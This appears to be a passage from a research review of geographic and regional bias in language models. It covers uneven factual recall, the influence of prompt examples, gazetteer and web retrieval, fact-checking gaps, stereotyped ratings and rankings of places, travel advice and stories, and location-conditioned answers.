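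Results from 2026 models are broadly consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 was nearly perfect on the questions about African politics and culture, but the strongest models had a wider gap than weaker ones on Nigerian statistics. *ListQA*, whose questions are hard even when they are about North America, found lower scores for Africa and Asia at every model size. Neither test isolates the effect of size, since developers also change the training data from one model to the next. The regression in *INCLUDE-2.0* did estimate that effect, but it concerned language rather than regional knowledge.

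## Examples in the prompt, place databases and web search

People can change the information a model has when it answers by putting examples in the prompt or connecting the model to a place database or search engine. This could narrow a regional gap, or create one if these sources cover some places better than others.

### Whether examples cause a gap

In Cafferata and colleagues' most uneven GPT-4o results on humanitarian documents, the model missed 35% of literal place names in Europe, compared with 9% in Africa and Asia and 8% in the Americas. They suggest that the cause may be the limited examples in the prompt, which possibly under-represented certain regions.

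Examples in the prompt are unlikely to explain the regional gap. The paper describes its set-up as zero-shot, which means that the prompt contained no worked examples unless the software library added some. A shortage of African and Asian examples should also raise the miss rate in Africa and Asia, but Europe did worst, and the miss rate was 17% in high-income countries and 9% in every other income group.

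Chance alone is not a good explanation either. The documents contain fewer than 160 literal European names, so a 35% miss rate means at most about 55 misses, while a true rate of 9% would produce only about 14. However, if a few documents repeat the same European names many times, one kind of mistake could account for most of the misses.

Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that examples can shift errors between regions. When Cafferata and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on the humanitarian documents, its miss rate fell from 67% to 50% in Asia and from 60% to 46% in Africa, but rose from 56% to 73% in Europe. The spaCy transformer also got worse in Europe after tuning. European names in those documents often belong to donors and agencies, so the tools may have learned to ignore them. This would not explain the zero-shot result, because GPT-4o had no such training and did not ignore European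 names. It marked places in Europe, but 74% of them were wrong.

The prompt for the other GPT-4o and GPT-5 set-ups is also evidence against a large effect. Its instructions illustrate the rules with places such as Cambridge, Germany, Patagonia, Buenos Aires and South Dakota, and none in Africa or Asia. These illustrations are not full worked examples, but despite their narrow geography, both models had near-equal miss rates when they marked names in a copy of the text.

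### Replacing Switzerland with Mali

Moayeri and colleagues tested the effect of the example country by repeating the World Bank questions with Colombia and then Mali as the example instead of Switzerland. They used only the 15 open-weight models to save money. The table shows the mean error for each income group.

| Country in the example | High | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low | Gap, low to high |
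|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.382 | 0.428 | 0.483 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.388 | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.412 | 0.437 | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, the gap in error between low- and high-income countries fell by more than half when Mali replaced Switzerland as the example in the prompt. The gap in median error also fell by about half, from 0.265 to 0.126. The researchers nevertheless write that using Mali "slightly reduced" the disparity and that the effect is weaker for median errors. They conclude that the choice of example does not alter their main findings, and high-income countries did have the smallest error with all three examples.

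About two thirds of the reduction in the mean gap came from smaller errors on low-income countries, and the rest came from larger errors on high-income ones. Each example seems to have helped with similar countries. The Swiss example gave the lowest errors for Europe and North America, the Colombian one for Latin America, and the Malian one for Sub-Saharan Africa.

This is probably because a model that is uncertain of an answer guesses a number close to the one in the example. Guesses near Switzerland's figure will usually be more accurate for rich countries, and guesses near Mali's for poor countries, even if the model has learned equally little about both groups.

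Part of the income gap in the main *WorldBench* results may therefore come from the Swiss example, at least for the open-weight models, which date from 2023 and have at most 14 billion parameters. The example should affect a stronger model less if that model can recall the right figure, but the check did not include GPT-4 or Gemini. It also used only one country at each income level, so some of the change could be specific to Mali.

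### An experiment to isolate the effect

The *WorldBench* check concerns numbers, and examples may work differently when a model extracts place names. To test this, researchers could write two versions of several example passages, changing only the names, such as Goma in one and Lyon in the other. They would keep the model, instructions, output format and test documents the same, and also test a prompt with no examples. They would also need far more European names than the humanitarian documents contain.

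A general improvement in both regions would not show that the location of the examples matters. The useful measure is whether examples from a region help that region more than they help others:

effect = (African misses with European examples − African misses with African examples) − (European misses with European examples − European misses with African examples)

If African examples cut misses in Africa from 12% to 9% and raised them in Europe from 5% to 7%, the effect would be 3 − (−2), or 5 percentage points. An effect near zero would mean that the location of the examples makes little difference. The same calculation for *WorldBench* gives 0.088 on its error scale, with Switzerland and Mali as the examples and high- and low-income countries as the groups.

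### What a place database leaves out

An agent that looks up place names depends on its gazetteer as well as its ability to read. *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) recounts that national mapping agencies traditionally compiled gazetteers for their own countries. The United Nations began work on a world gazetteer in the 1950s but never completed it because of differences among countries. GeoNames instead combines freely available national databases with entries from volunteers, so its coverage of a country whose government publishes no list depends on volunteers.

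GeoNames' coverage is very uneven but does not simply follow wealth. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer* (2013) used data from May 2013, when the United States had a quarter of all the place names. Nepal had more than India and the United Kingdom combined, apparently because of a project the European Union funded in 2001. Iran had almost as many as Germany, and North Korea almost as many as Austria.

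American intelligence work may explain some of these counts. Many GeoNames place names outside the United States and Canada came from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports military operations and disaster relief. The main sources for GeoNames included German and Austrian government bodies, but no institutions from Iran or North Korea. Haiti also had dense coverage because volunteers mapped it intensively after the 2010 earthquake.

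*Mapping information wealth and poverty* (Graham and De Sabbata, 2015) likewise found that coverage was related to a country's wealth, population, and policies on internet access and open data. A poor country may therefore have good coverage if its government publishes map data or if a foreign agency or aid project has taken an interest in it. This complicates the idea that thin coverage explains the humanitarian agent's higher error rate in low-income countries. Many humanitarian reports concern wars and disasters, which sometimes lead people to map a country in unusual detail.

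These counts are old, and they show how many names a country has rather than what share of its places they cover. To measure coverage, researchers would need to check how many places on an independent list, such as the villages in a national census, appear in GeoNames. Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves (2017), in *A quantitative analysis of global gazetteers*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to how completeness varies between countries, although it affects geocoding.

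A place that has an entry can still be overlooked. When the Oxford Internet Institute counted only cities and towns, Europe's share rose and coverage of Africa and Asia thinned, because most African and Asian entries listed a population of zero. A geoparser that picks the most populous match will skip such an entry whenever another place with the same name has a recorded population. A language model can avoid this mistake by using the surrounding text.

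If a report mentions a village in a named district and GeoNames lacks the village, the agent that Cafferata and colleagues tested has a rule to select the district. This is reasonable, but an aid agency's map would then show the event at the district's coordinates, perhaps far from the village. Reports about several villages missing from GeoNames in the same district would all appear at one point.

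These errors can spread to other datasets. The Oxford Internet Institute warned that places missing from a gazetteer are unlikely to appear in any data that researchers geocode with it, and that heavily mapped conflict zones may look more prominent than they should.

### Looking up statistics

Searching for a fact can remove most of a gap when every country has a suitable source. Moayeri and colleagues tested Cohere's Command model with and without web retrieval. Retrieval reduced its mean error on World Bank statistics from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. That remaining gap was the smallest of any model tested and about what random groups of countries would produce.

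Its best and worst regions still differed by at least 0.1, as they did for every other model in the test. Part of that difference could be due to chance, since some of the seven regions contained very few countries.

Retrieval probably worked so well for poor countries because the World Bank publishes the same kinds of statistics for nearly every country. A search for Chad's unemployment rate can find a page much like the one for Switzerland. This result comes from one 2023 model, but the large drop in the income gap fits the view that much of the gap came from poor recall rather than an inability to handle facts about poor countries.

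A model can also name a source without having consulted it. Moayeri and colleagues found 650 responses that mentioned the World Bank, most of them from models with no access to its data. These responses had a mean error of 0.465, and answers with apparent citations were no more accurate than those without.

### Checking claims with Wikipedia

Retrieval from an encyclopaedia did not narrow the regional gap when models checked news claims. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) collected 600 statements from 2017 to 2023, 100 from each of six regions. Half were false claims that the news agency AFP had investigated, and half were true statements from news outlets. The models labelled each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong.

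In the first condition, the models saw only the statement. In the second, they could also look up Wikipedia articles. In the third, they received the news article or fact-check the statement came from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the "Global North" and then for the "Global South".

| Information supplied | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
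| Statement only | 74.7 / 55.3 | 92.0 / 77.7 | 89.0 / 75.3 |
| Wikipedia | 42.3 / 23.3 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 88.3 / 72.0 |
| The matching article | 99.7 / 97.7 | 99.0 / 98.3 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

The gap was 14 to 19 percentage points with the statement alone, 16 to 29 points with Wikipedia, and 1 to 2 points with the matching article. With Wikipedia, the gap doubled for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stayed at 19 points for GPT-4o.

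Coelho and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 29.5% higher for the Global North. This relative difference matches the average of the nine ratios in the table. Two of the ratios raise that average considerably, because GPT-4o and Claude with Wikipedia were over 80% more accurate on the North. Averaging the accuracy scores first gives 83% for the North and 70% for the South, a difference of 13 points, or 18%.

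GPT-4o and Claude were less accurate with Wikipedia because they answered "unclear" more often, though they gave fewer wrong verdicts. GPT-4o's "unclear" answers rose from 184 to 396, while its wrong "true" or "false" verdicts fell from 26 to 7. Claude's "unclear" answers rose from 49 to 285, and its wrong verdicts fell from 42 to 24. Llama rarely answered "unclear" in either condition, and its accuracy fell by only 2 points.

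Most of the regional gap came from "unclear" answers. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o failed on about 57 more Southern statements than Northern ones, but it gave only 7 wrong verdicts in all, so at least 50 of the extra failures must have been "unclear". By the same reasoning, at least 63 of Claude's 87 extra failures were "unclear". Users asking about Africa or Latin America were therefore more likely to get no verdict, which is usually less harmful than a false one but still leaves them without help.

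Wikipedia's uneven coverage could have caused this. The New Statesman (2014) reported that 84% of location-tagged Wikipedia articles in 44 languages were about Europe or North America, and that Antarctica had more articles than any African country. But those figures are old, and Coelho and colleagues did not measure how often Wikipedia contained evidence for the statements. Alternatively, an encyclopaedia may be a poor place to check news. In one case, GPT-4o had to judge a claim about remarks Vladimir Putin supposedly made about "rich Africans". It looked for two sections that did not exist in the article on Putin, read a section about his public image and answered "false".

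As is usual in regional comparisons, each region had different statements, some of which may have been harder to check. Coelho and colleagues also counted the whole Asia-Pacific region as part of the Global North. Neither problem explains why the gap changed between conditions, since the statements and groups stayed the same.

The results with the matching article are close to a best case, because the models did not have to find the article and a fact-check usually states whether the claim is true. GPT-4o failed on 1 Northern statement and 7 Southern ones, so scores were too close to perfect for a large gap to appear. The three models could use a clear source about any of the six regions, but the test does not show that they would do equally well with long or conflicting sources.

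### Supplying the page that contains the answer

In *ListQA*, giving newer models the Wikipedia page behind each question also raised their scores by 34 to 65 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, from 16.0% to 80.5%. Extra reasoning without the page added only 3 to 9 points for the models tested both ways. Gemma scored well below GPT-5.4 mini from memory but above it when both had the page, so a model's factual recall does not reliably predict how well it uses a source.

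*ListQA* compared regions only when models answered without the page, so its results do not show whether the page narrowed the gap between North America and Africa. Most of the questions are about North America, so Opus 4.6 could score 84.7% overall with 90% on those questions and only 66% on the rest.

A useful page also existed for every question in the test, because the annotators wrote each one from a Wikipedia table. Someone asking about a district with no such table would not get the same benefit.

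### Today's news from 18 countries

When a request is open-ended, the search system also has to determine which places are relevant. BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues examined this in *Using LLMs for News* with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search for current information. They used VPNs to appear to be in 18 countries and asked each system in English for the day's news, three times a day for six days in February 2026. This produced 972 answers.

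The answers mentioned the United States prominently in every country. BhanuSree and colleagues counted place names in the answers but did not analyse the sources cited, so this is evidence about which places the systems covered, not whose reporting they used. Stories about the United States could have come from American newspapers, local newspapers or international news agencies.

They measured how local the news was by averaging the distance between the user's apparent location and the places in the answer, scaled from 0 (local) to 1 (distant). France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. They interpret the pattern as a tendency to give users in the Southern Hemisphere global instead of local news.

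Geography could produce much of that difference even if everyone received the same answer. Washington, London, Kyiv, Jerusalem and Beijing, for example, are on average about 4,000 km from Paris and 12,800 km from Buenos Aires, so the same news about them would look much less local in Argentina. The researchers also used spaCy to find the place names, and in earlier tests it often missed less prominent places, which could make local coverage look thinner than it was.

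The prominence of the United States is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on distance. But it may partly reflect that week's news, and the prompt did not ask for local news. Comparing the results with the front pages of each country's newspapers would show more clearly what the systems left out. Countries with greater internet access did not consistently appear more often. India and Kenya appeared often, while South Korea and the United Kingdom, where a larger share of people are online, appeared less often.

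### When a search narrows a gap

The different results for World Bank statistics and Wikipedia make sense if retrieval depends mainly on how often a model finds the answer. For a question with a known answer,

accuracy = c × r + (1 − c) × m

where c is the share of questions for which the search finds the answer, r is the model's accuracy when it has the answer in front of it, and m is its accuracy on the remaining questions. The following invented example assumes that r is 98% in both countries, and that the model's accuracy from memory is 75% for the rich country and 60% for the poor one.

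| Search | Rich country | Poor country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Finds 95% of answers in both countries | 97% | 96% | 1 point |
| Finds 95% in the rich country and 40% in the poor one, otherwise uses memory | 97% | 75% | 22 points |
| Finds the same shares, otherwise answers "unclear" | 93% | 39% | 54 points |

The gap nearly disappears when the search works equally well for both countries, but grows when it works much better for the rich country, even though the model also becomes more accurate about the poor one. If the model stops using its memory whenever a search fails, its accuracy on the poor country can be lower than without search. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have behaved somewhat like this with Wikipedia.

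Models do not always use a source equally well for every country, although the example assumes they do. Böckling and colleagues found that the regional gap on geographic calculations grew when they gave the models the necessary facts. For simple factual questions, though, finding the right source seems to be a larger problem than using it.

Better search could therefore help much more with some questions than with others. Most of the Nigerian statistics that the strongest models could not give correctly in *NaijaFacts* come from a single survey report, so a model that found the report should be able to answer many of those questions. But better search of GeoNames cannot find a village that is missing from the database.

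## How models rate and describe places

A model can become more accurate about places without judging them more evenly, because it may learn each country's infant mortality rate from the same text that leads it to associate poorer countries with less intelligent people. The few comparisons of older and newer models, all from before 2025, suggest that newer models expressed such judgements less often or less strongly, but do not show that the underlying associations had disappeared.

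### Rating the people who live somewhere

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 locations around the world. Each prompt gave the location's coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places, and asked for a score from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to all other inhabited locations. The study recorded each model's most probable rating. For two OpenAI models, it also calculated an average weighted by the probability of each possible first digit. If a model gives a 60% probability to 6 and 40% to 7, the weighted rating is 6.4.

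Six of the topics had known answers, including infant mortality, population density and temperature. The researchers compared the models' ratings with the true values using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.89, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on temperature, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.85 on infant mortality.

Manvi and colleagues then used the same prompts to get ratings of residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They argue that an unbiased model would give every location the same score, answer at random or decline to answer. Instead, scores tended to rise with infant survival, which they used as a stand-in for living conditions. The highest correlation was 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's intelligence ratings. Across the five models, low ratings clustered in Africa, South Asia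 and parts of the Middle East. No such clusters appeared for topics that should hardly vary by place, such as body temperature.

The ratings depended heavily on the name of the country or state. Without the address, the correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo's attractiveness ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.34. Restoring only the state and country raised it to 0.49.

A correlation shows how closely two rankings agree but not how far apart the ratings are. A model that rates rich places 5.1 and poor ones 5.0 can have the same correlation as one that rates them 9 and 2. Manvi and colleagues therefore combined three quantities:

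bias score = ρ × D × a²

Here ρ is the correlation between the ratings and infant survival, D is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. For morality, Gemini Pro had a correlation of 0.63 and an average distance of 1.23, and it answered every question, so its score was 0.77. GPT-4 Turbo's score was 0.01, because its ratings hardly varied and had little relation to infant survival. Because the answer rate is squared, declining questions lowers a model's bias score a lot. Mixtral 8x7B answered 67% of the questions about intelligence, which cut its score from 0.42 to 0.19.

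The table sets each model's average correlation with the true values on the six factual topics beside its average bias score.

| Model | Accuracy on factual topics | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The most accurate and the least accurate model had the lowest bias scores, so accuracy was a poor predictor of bias. Llama 2's ratings varied less than the other models' on all six factual topics. Its low bias score may therefore come partly from rating everything within a narrow range of the scale.

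GPT-4 Turbo's low score also depends partly on which ratings are used. Its most probable ratings of intelligence were nearly the same everywhere, and their correlation with infant survival was 0.22. With weighted ratings, the correlation rose to 0.59, and for morality it rose from 0.10 to 0.55. The model still associated better living conditions with smarter and more moral people, but usually too weakly to change its most probable rating. The association would hardly be noticeable to someone asking for a rating, but it might show if the model had to choose between two places, because even a small difference can decide a choice.

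### Choosing between two places

Kerche and colleagues used choices of this kind in their audit of ChatGPT, published in January 2026. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million queries through OpenAI's API to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. They compared the two models on a single question, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, and the choices differed by 3%.

The audit used 311 questions, such as which of two countries is safer or has better bread. It covered 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. The prompt required a reply with only a name and included the line "You have to pick one." Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. If the model chose the same place both times, that place gained a point and the other lost one. Otherwise, neither score changed. A country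 could therefore score from −196 to 196 on each question.

In the ranking of where people are smarter, every high-income country was in the top group. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle, and Chad came last. Other questions produced different orders. Iran ranked first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", while Brazil and Nigeria both ranked high for music.

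The contrast between rich and poor places can appear within one city or region as well as between continents. Within cities, the model tended to say that people were more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. In Brazil, it ranked São Paulo and other richer states as smarter than northern states such as Maranhão, where more of the population is Black, mixed-race or Indigenous. Manvi and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in the San Francisco Bay Area, where GPT-3.5 Turbo rated Oakland residents as less intelligent than those of wealthier Palo Alto.

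Kerche and colleagues mostly interpreted maps and did not test statistically how closely the rankings followed income or race. They conclude that bias is a built-in feature of generative AI, but an audit of essentially one model cannot establish this. Graham says in the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that AI amplifies the biases in its data. The audit did not measure amplification, which would require comparing the model's choices with its training text or with people's answers to the same questions.

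### Whether forcing a choice creates the ranking

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Axios (*Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, 2026) that forced-choice prompts and older models do not reflect typical use or the behaviour of current models. If ChatGPT would normally decline to say which country has smarter people, a ranking built from forced answers describes responses that users rarely see.

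Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt suppresses ambiguity and nuance. When they asked ChatGPT on its website which country is the best in the world, it discussed several criteria instead of naming a winner. The countries it mentioned were still all high-income, and most were Western.

The forced ranking at least partly reflected the model's preferences. A model with no preference would choose at random or by the order of the names, and at least half of the pairs would end in ties. In the audit, ties and refusals together made up about 16% of the comparisons between countries. But the researchers had set the model to give its most probable answer nearly every time, so even a slight preference could produce a consistent winner if it outweighed the effect of the order of the names. The ranking therefore shows the direction of the model's preferences but doesn't measure their strength.

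Ties and refusals were most common on questions about ugliness, stupidity and laziness, and least common on topics such as safety and political stability. The model apparently avoided some insulting comparisons even when instructed to choose.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, published in the same month, measured how often models choose when they are freer to decline. Between July and September 2024, the researchers gave each of ten models 100 prompts, once each and mostly through ordinary chat interfaces. In one prompt, the user has time to interview only one of two candidates, one from India and one from the UK, and asks for a one-word answer. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts each model answered with a choice.

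| Model | Choices | Model | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 40 |
| Llama 3 | 78 | Claude 3 Opus | 32 |
| Gemma 7B | 69 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31 |
| Vicuna-13B | 60 | Mistral 7B | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 |

GPT-4o avoided choosing in 42 of the 100 cases, which supports OpenAI's point that forced answers can misrepresent normal behaviour. The study counts a high number of choices as regional bias, but it did not record which regions the models favoured, so a model that always picked the British candidate would get the same score as one that chose at random.

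Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the ranking changes with the task. They ran a smaller version of the audit on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two Llama models, using 15 countries and six questions. The models could reason before choosing. Some prompts contained only the question, while others made it part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a video blog script.

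The lean towards the Global North is the average rank of the eight countries in the Global South minus the average rank of the seven in the North. It is 7.5 if every Northern country ranks above every Southern one, and negative if the South ranks higher on average. On four subjective questions, about vibes, beautiful people, cool people and interesting culture, the Claude, Mistral and Qwen models leaned towards the South. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the North by 2.7 places when given only the question, but by only 0.7 when writing a video script. All five models leaned more towards the North when given only the question than they did on average across the tasks.

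The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B answer immediately, as in the original audit. Its Northern preference then grew to about 3.4 places on the question alone and 2.4 in the video script. For this model, the audit's format exaggerated an existing preference.

These results suggest that models do not have one fixed ranking of places. They do not overturn the audit's findings on intelligence, because none of the four subjective questions concerned intelligence or morality. Some non-Western countries also ranked highly for vibes and music in the original audit. The 15 countries included Kenya and Nigeria but no low-income country such as Chad.

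Models can also favour richer countries when they aren't forced to choose between two places. Manvi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, on the ChatGPT website, to list countries with, for example, warm or hard-working neighbours. Across 50 answers, countries with higher infant survival appeared more often (a correlation of 0.56). Median infant mortality was 3.15 per 1,000 births in the countries it mentioned and 14 in those it left out. But three of the five requests asked where to live, so the model may have favoured places with good living conditions instead of judging their people.

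### Travel advice and stories

Requests for travel advice and stories are closer to everyday use. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) found in *Richer Output for Richer Countries* that travel made up 1.7% of the queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, and stories 1.5%. They collected more than 300,000 responses from five models to requests such as "Write a story of a family from [place]", using cities, towns and villages with more than 1,000 inhabitants.

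A response gets a higher uniqueness score when its words rarely appear in responses about other places. The word "dosa", for instance, raises the score of a response about India. The table shows how much less unique travel advice was for Sub-Saharan Africa than for North America, and how two measures correlated with a country's GDP per person.

| Model | Shortfall in uniqueness, Africa | Uniqueness of advice and GDP per person | Hardship in stories and GDP per person |
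|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 0.39 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39% | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 0.35 | −0.50 |

The larger Llama and Mistral models showed a similar pattern to the smaller ones. Uniqueness correlated more strongly with how often a country appears in the Pile (0.45 to 0.53) than with GDP per person, and India was among the highest-scoring countries for every model. Both findings fit the view that the amount of text about a country matters more than its wealth.

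The sampling may have exaggerated the African shortfall. The researchers drew up to 25 places from each country, and Sub-Saharan Africa has more than 40 countries, while North America has only a few. Words that apply to many African places would therefore recur in hundreds of responses and lower each response's uniqueness.

Stories set in North America mentioned about twice as many places as those set in Sub-Saharan Africa. But Bhagat and colleagues counted the names with spaCy, which tends to miss less prominent places, so the true difference may be smaller. They also did not check whether the places in the travel advice existed or were near the destination, so a longer list is not necessarily better. GPT-4 was more likely to say that it did not know a destination, or that the place was not known for tourism, when the country was poor. These answers are less helpful than good advice but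 better than an invented itinerary.

GPT-4 labeled 47% of the stories about Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those about North America as containing hardship. About 99% of all the stories also expressed some joy. Families in Niger face more poverty than families in Canada, so equal percentages are not an obvious target. Stories by local writers would be a better benchmark, but the study had none. Still, the difference means that someone who reads many such stories will mostly meet struggling characters in some countries and comfortable ones in others.

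### When the model knows where the user is

Companies often add a user's location to the prompt so that chatbots give local answers. This could stop a model from citing American employment law to someone in Ghana, but it also affects answers to which location is irrelevant. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) paired 100 prompts unrelated to geography with each of 193 countries. When the prompt gave the user's location as Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide in Kiribati.

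When the models were given no location, at most 0.04% of answers mentioned the country in question. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) stated the location, the share was 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12.2% for GPT-5-nano, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 21.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The system prompt also told the model to avoid being generic, which may have encouraged local references. This wording cannot be the only cause, because Claude mentioned the country in 16.0% of answers when given a short user profile without that wording.

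The effect was strongest for countries in Oceania and generally weakest for those in Asia. It was not significantly related to GDP per person or internet use. Col and Chan counted only explicit references to a country, so their results do not show whether the answers were worse or more stereotyped for some users than for others. Some people may also like a local reference.

### Older and newer models

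Two of these studies compared older and newer models from the same company. In the tests by Manvi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's average bias score was about half that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer model was less biased on attractiveness, morality and intelligence, but its bias scores on likability and work ethic were roughly twice as high.

The weighted ratings changed less. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated less strongly with infant survival than GPT-3.5 Turbo's for intelligence (0.59 against 0.70) and attractiveness (0.35 against 0.56), but more strongly for likability, morality and work ethic. The newer model therefore gave flatter ratings on some topics, but it did not consistently stop rating people more favorably in places with better living conditions.

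In the 100-prompt study, GPT-3.5 made a choice on 95 prompts and GPT-4o on 58. Google's and Anthropic's newer models also chose less often than their older ones, but by only 9 and 7 prompts, which could be chance. Greater capability does not seem to be the main reason for declining to choose, since Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, made fewer than half as many choices as GPT-4o did.

None of the studies that tested models from 2025 or 2026 compared successive generations of one company's models. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the Global South on subjective questions, but they tested no earlier Claude model, so it is unclear whether the lean is new. They also tested no OpenAI model. OpenAI may be right that its current models handle such comparisons better than GPT-4o-mini did, but these studies did not test that.
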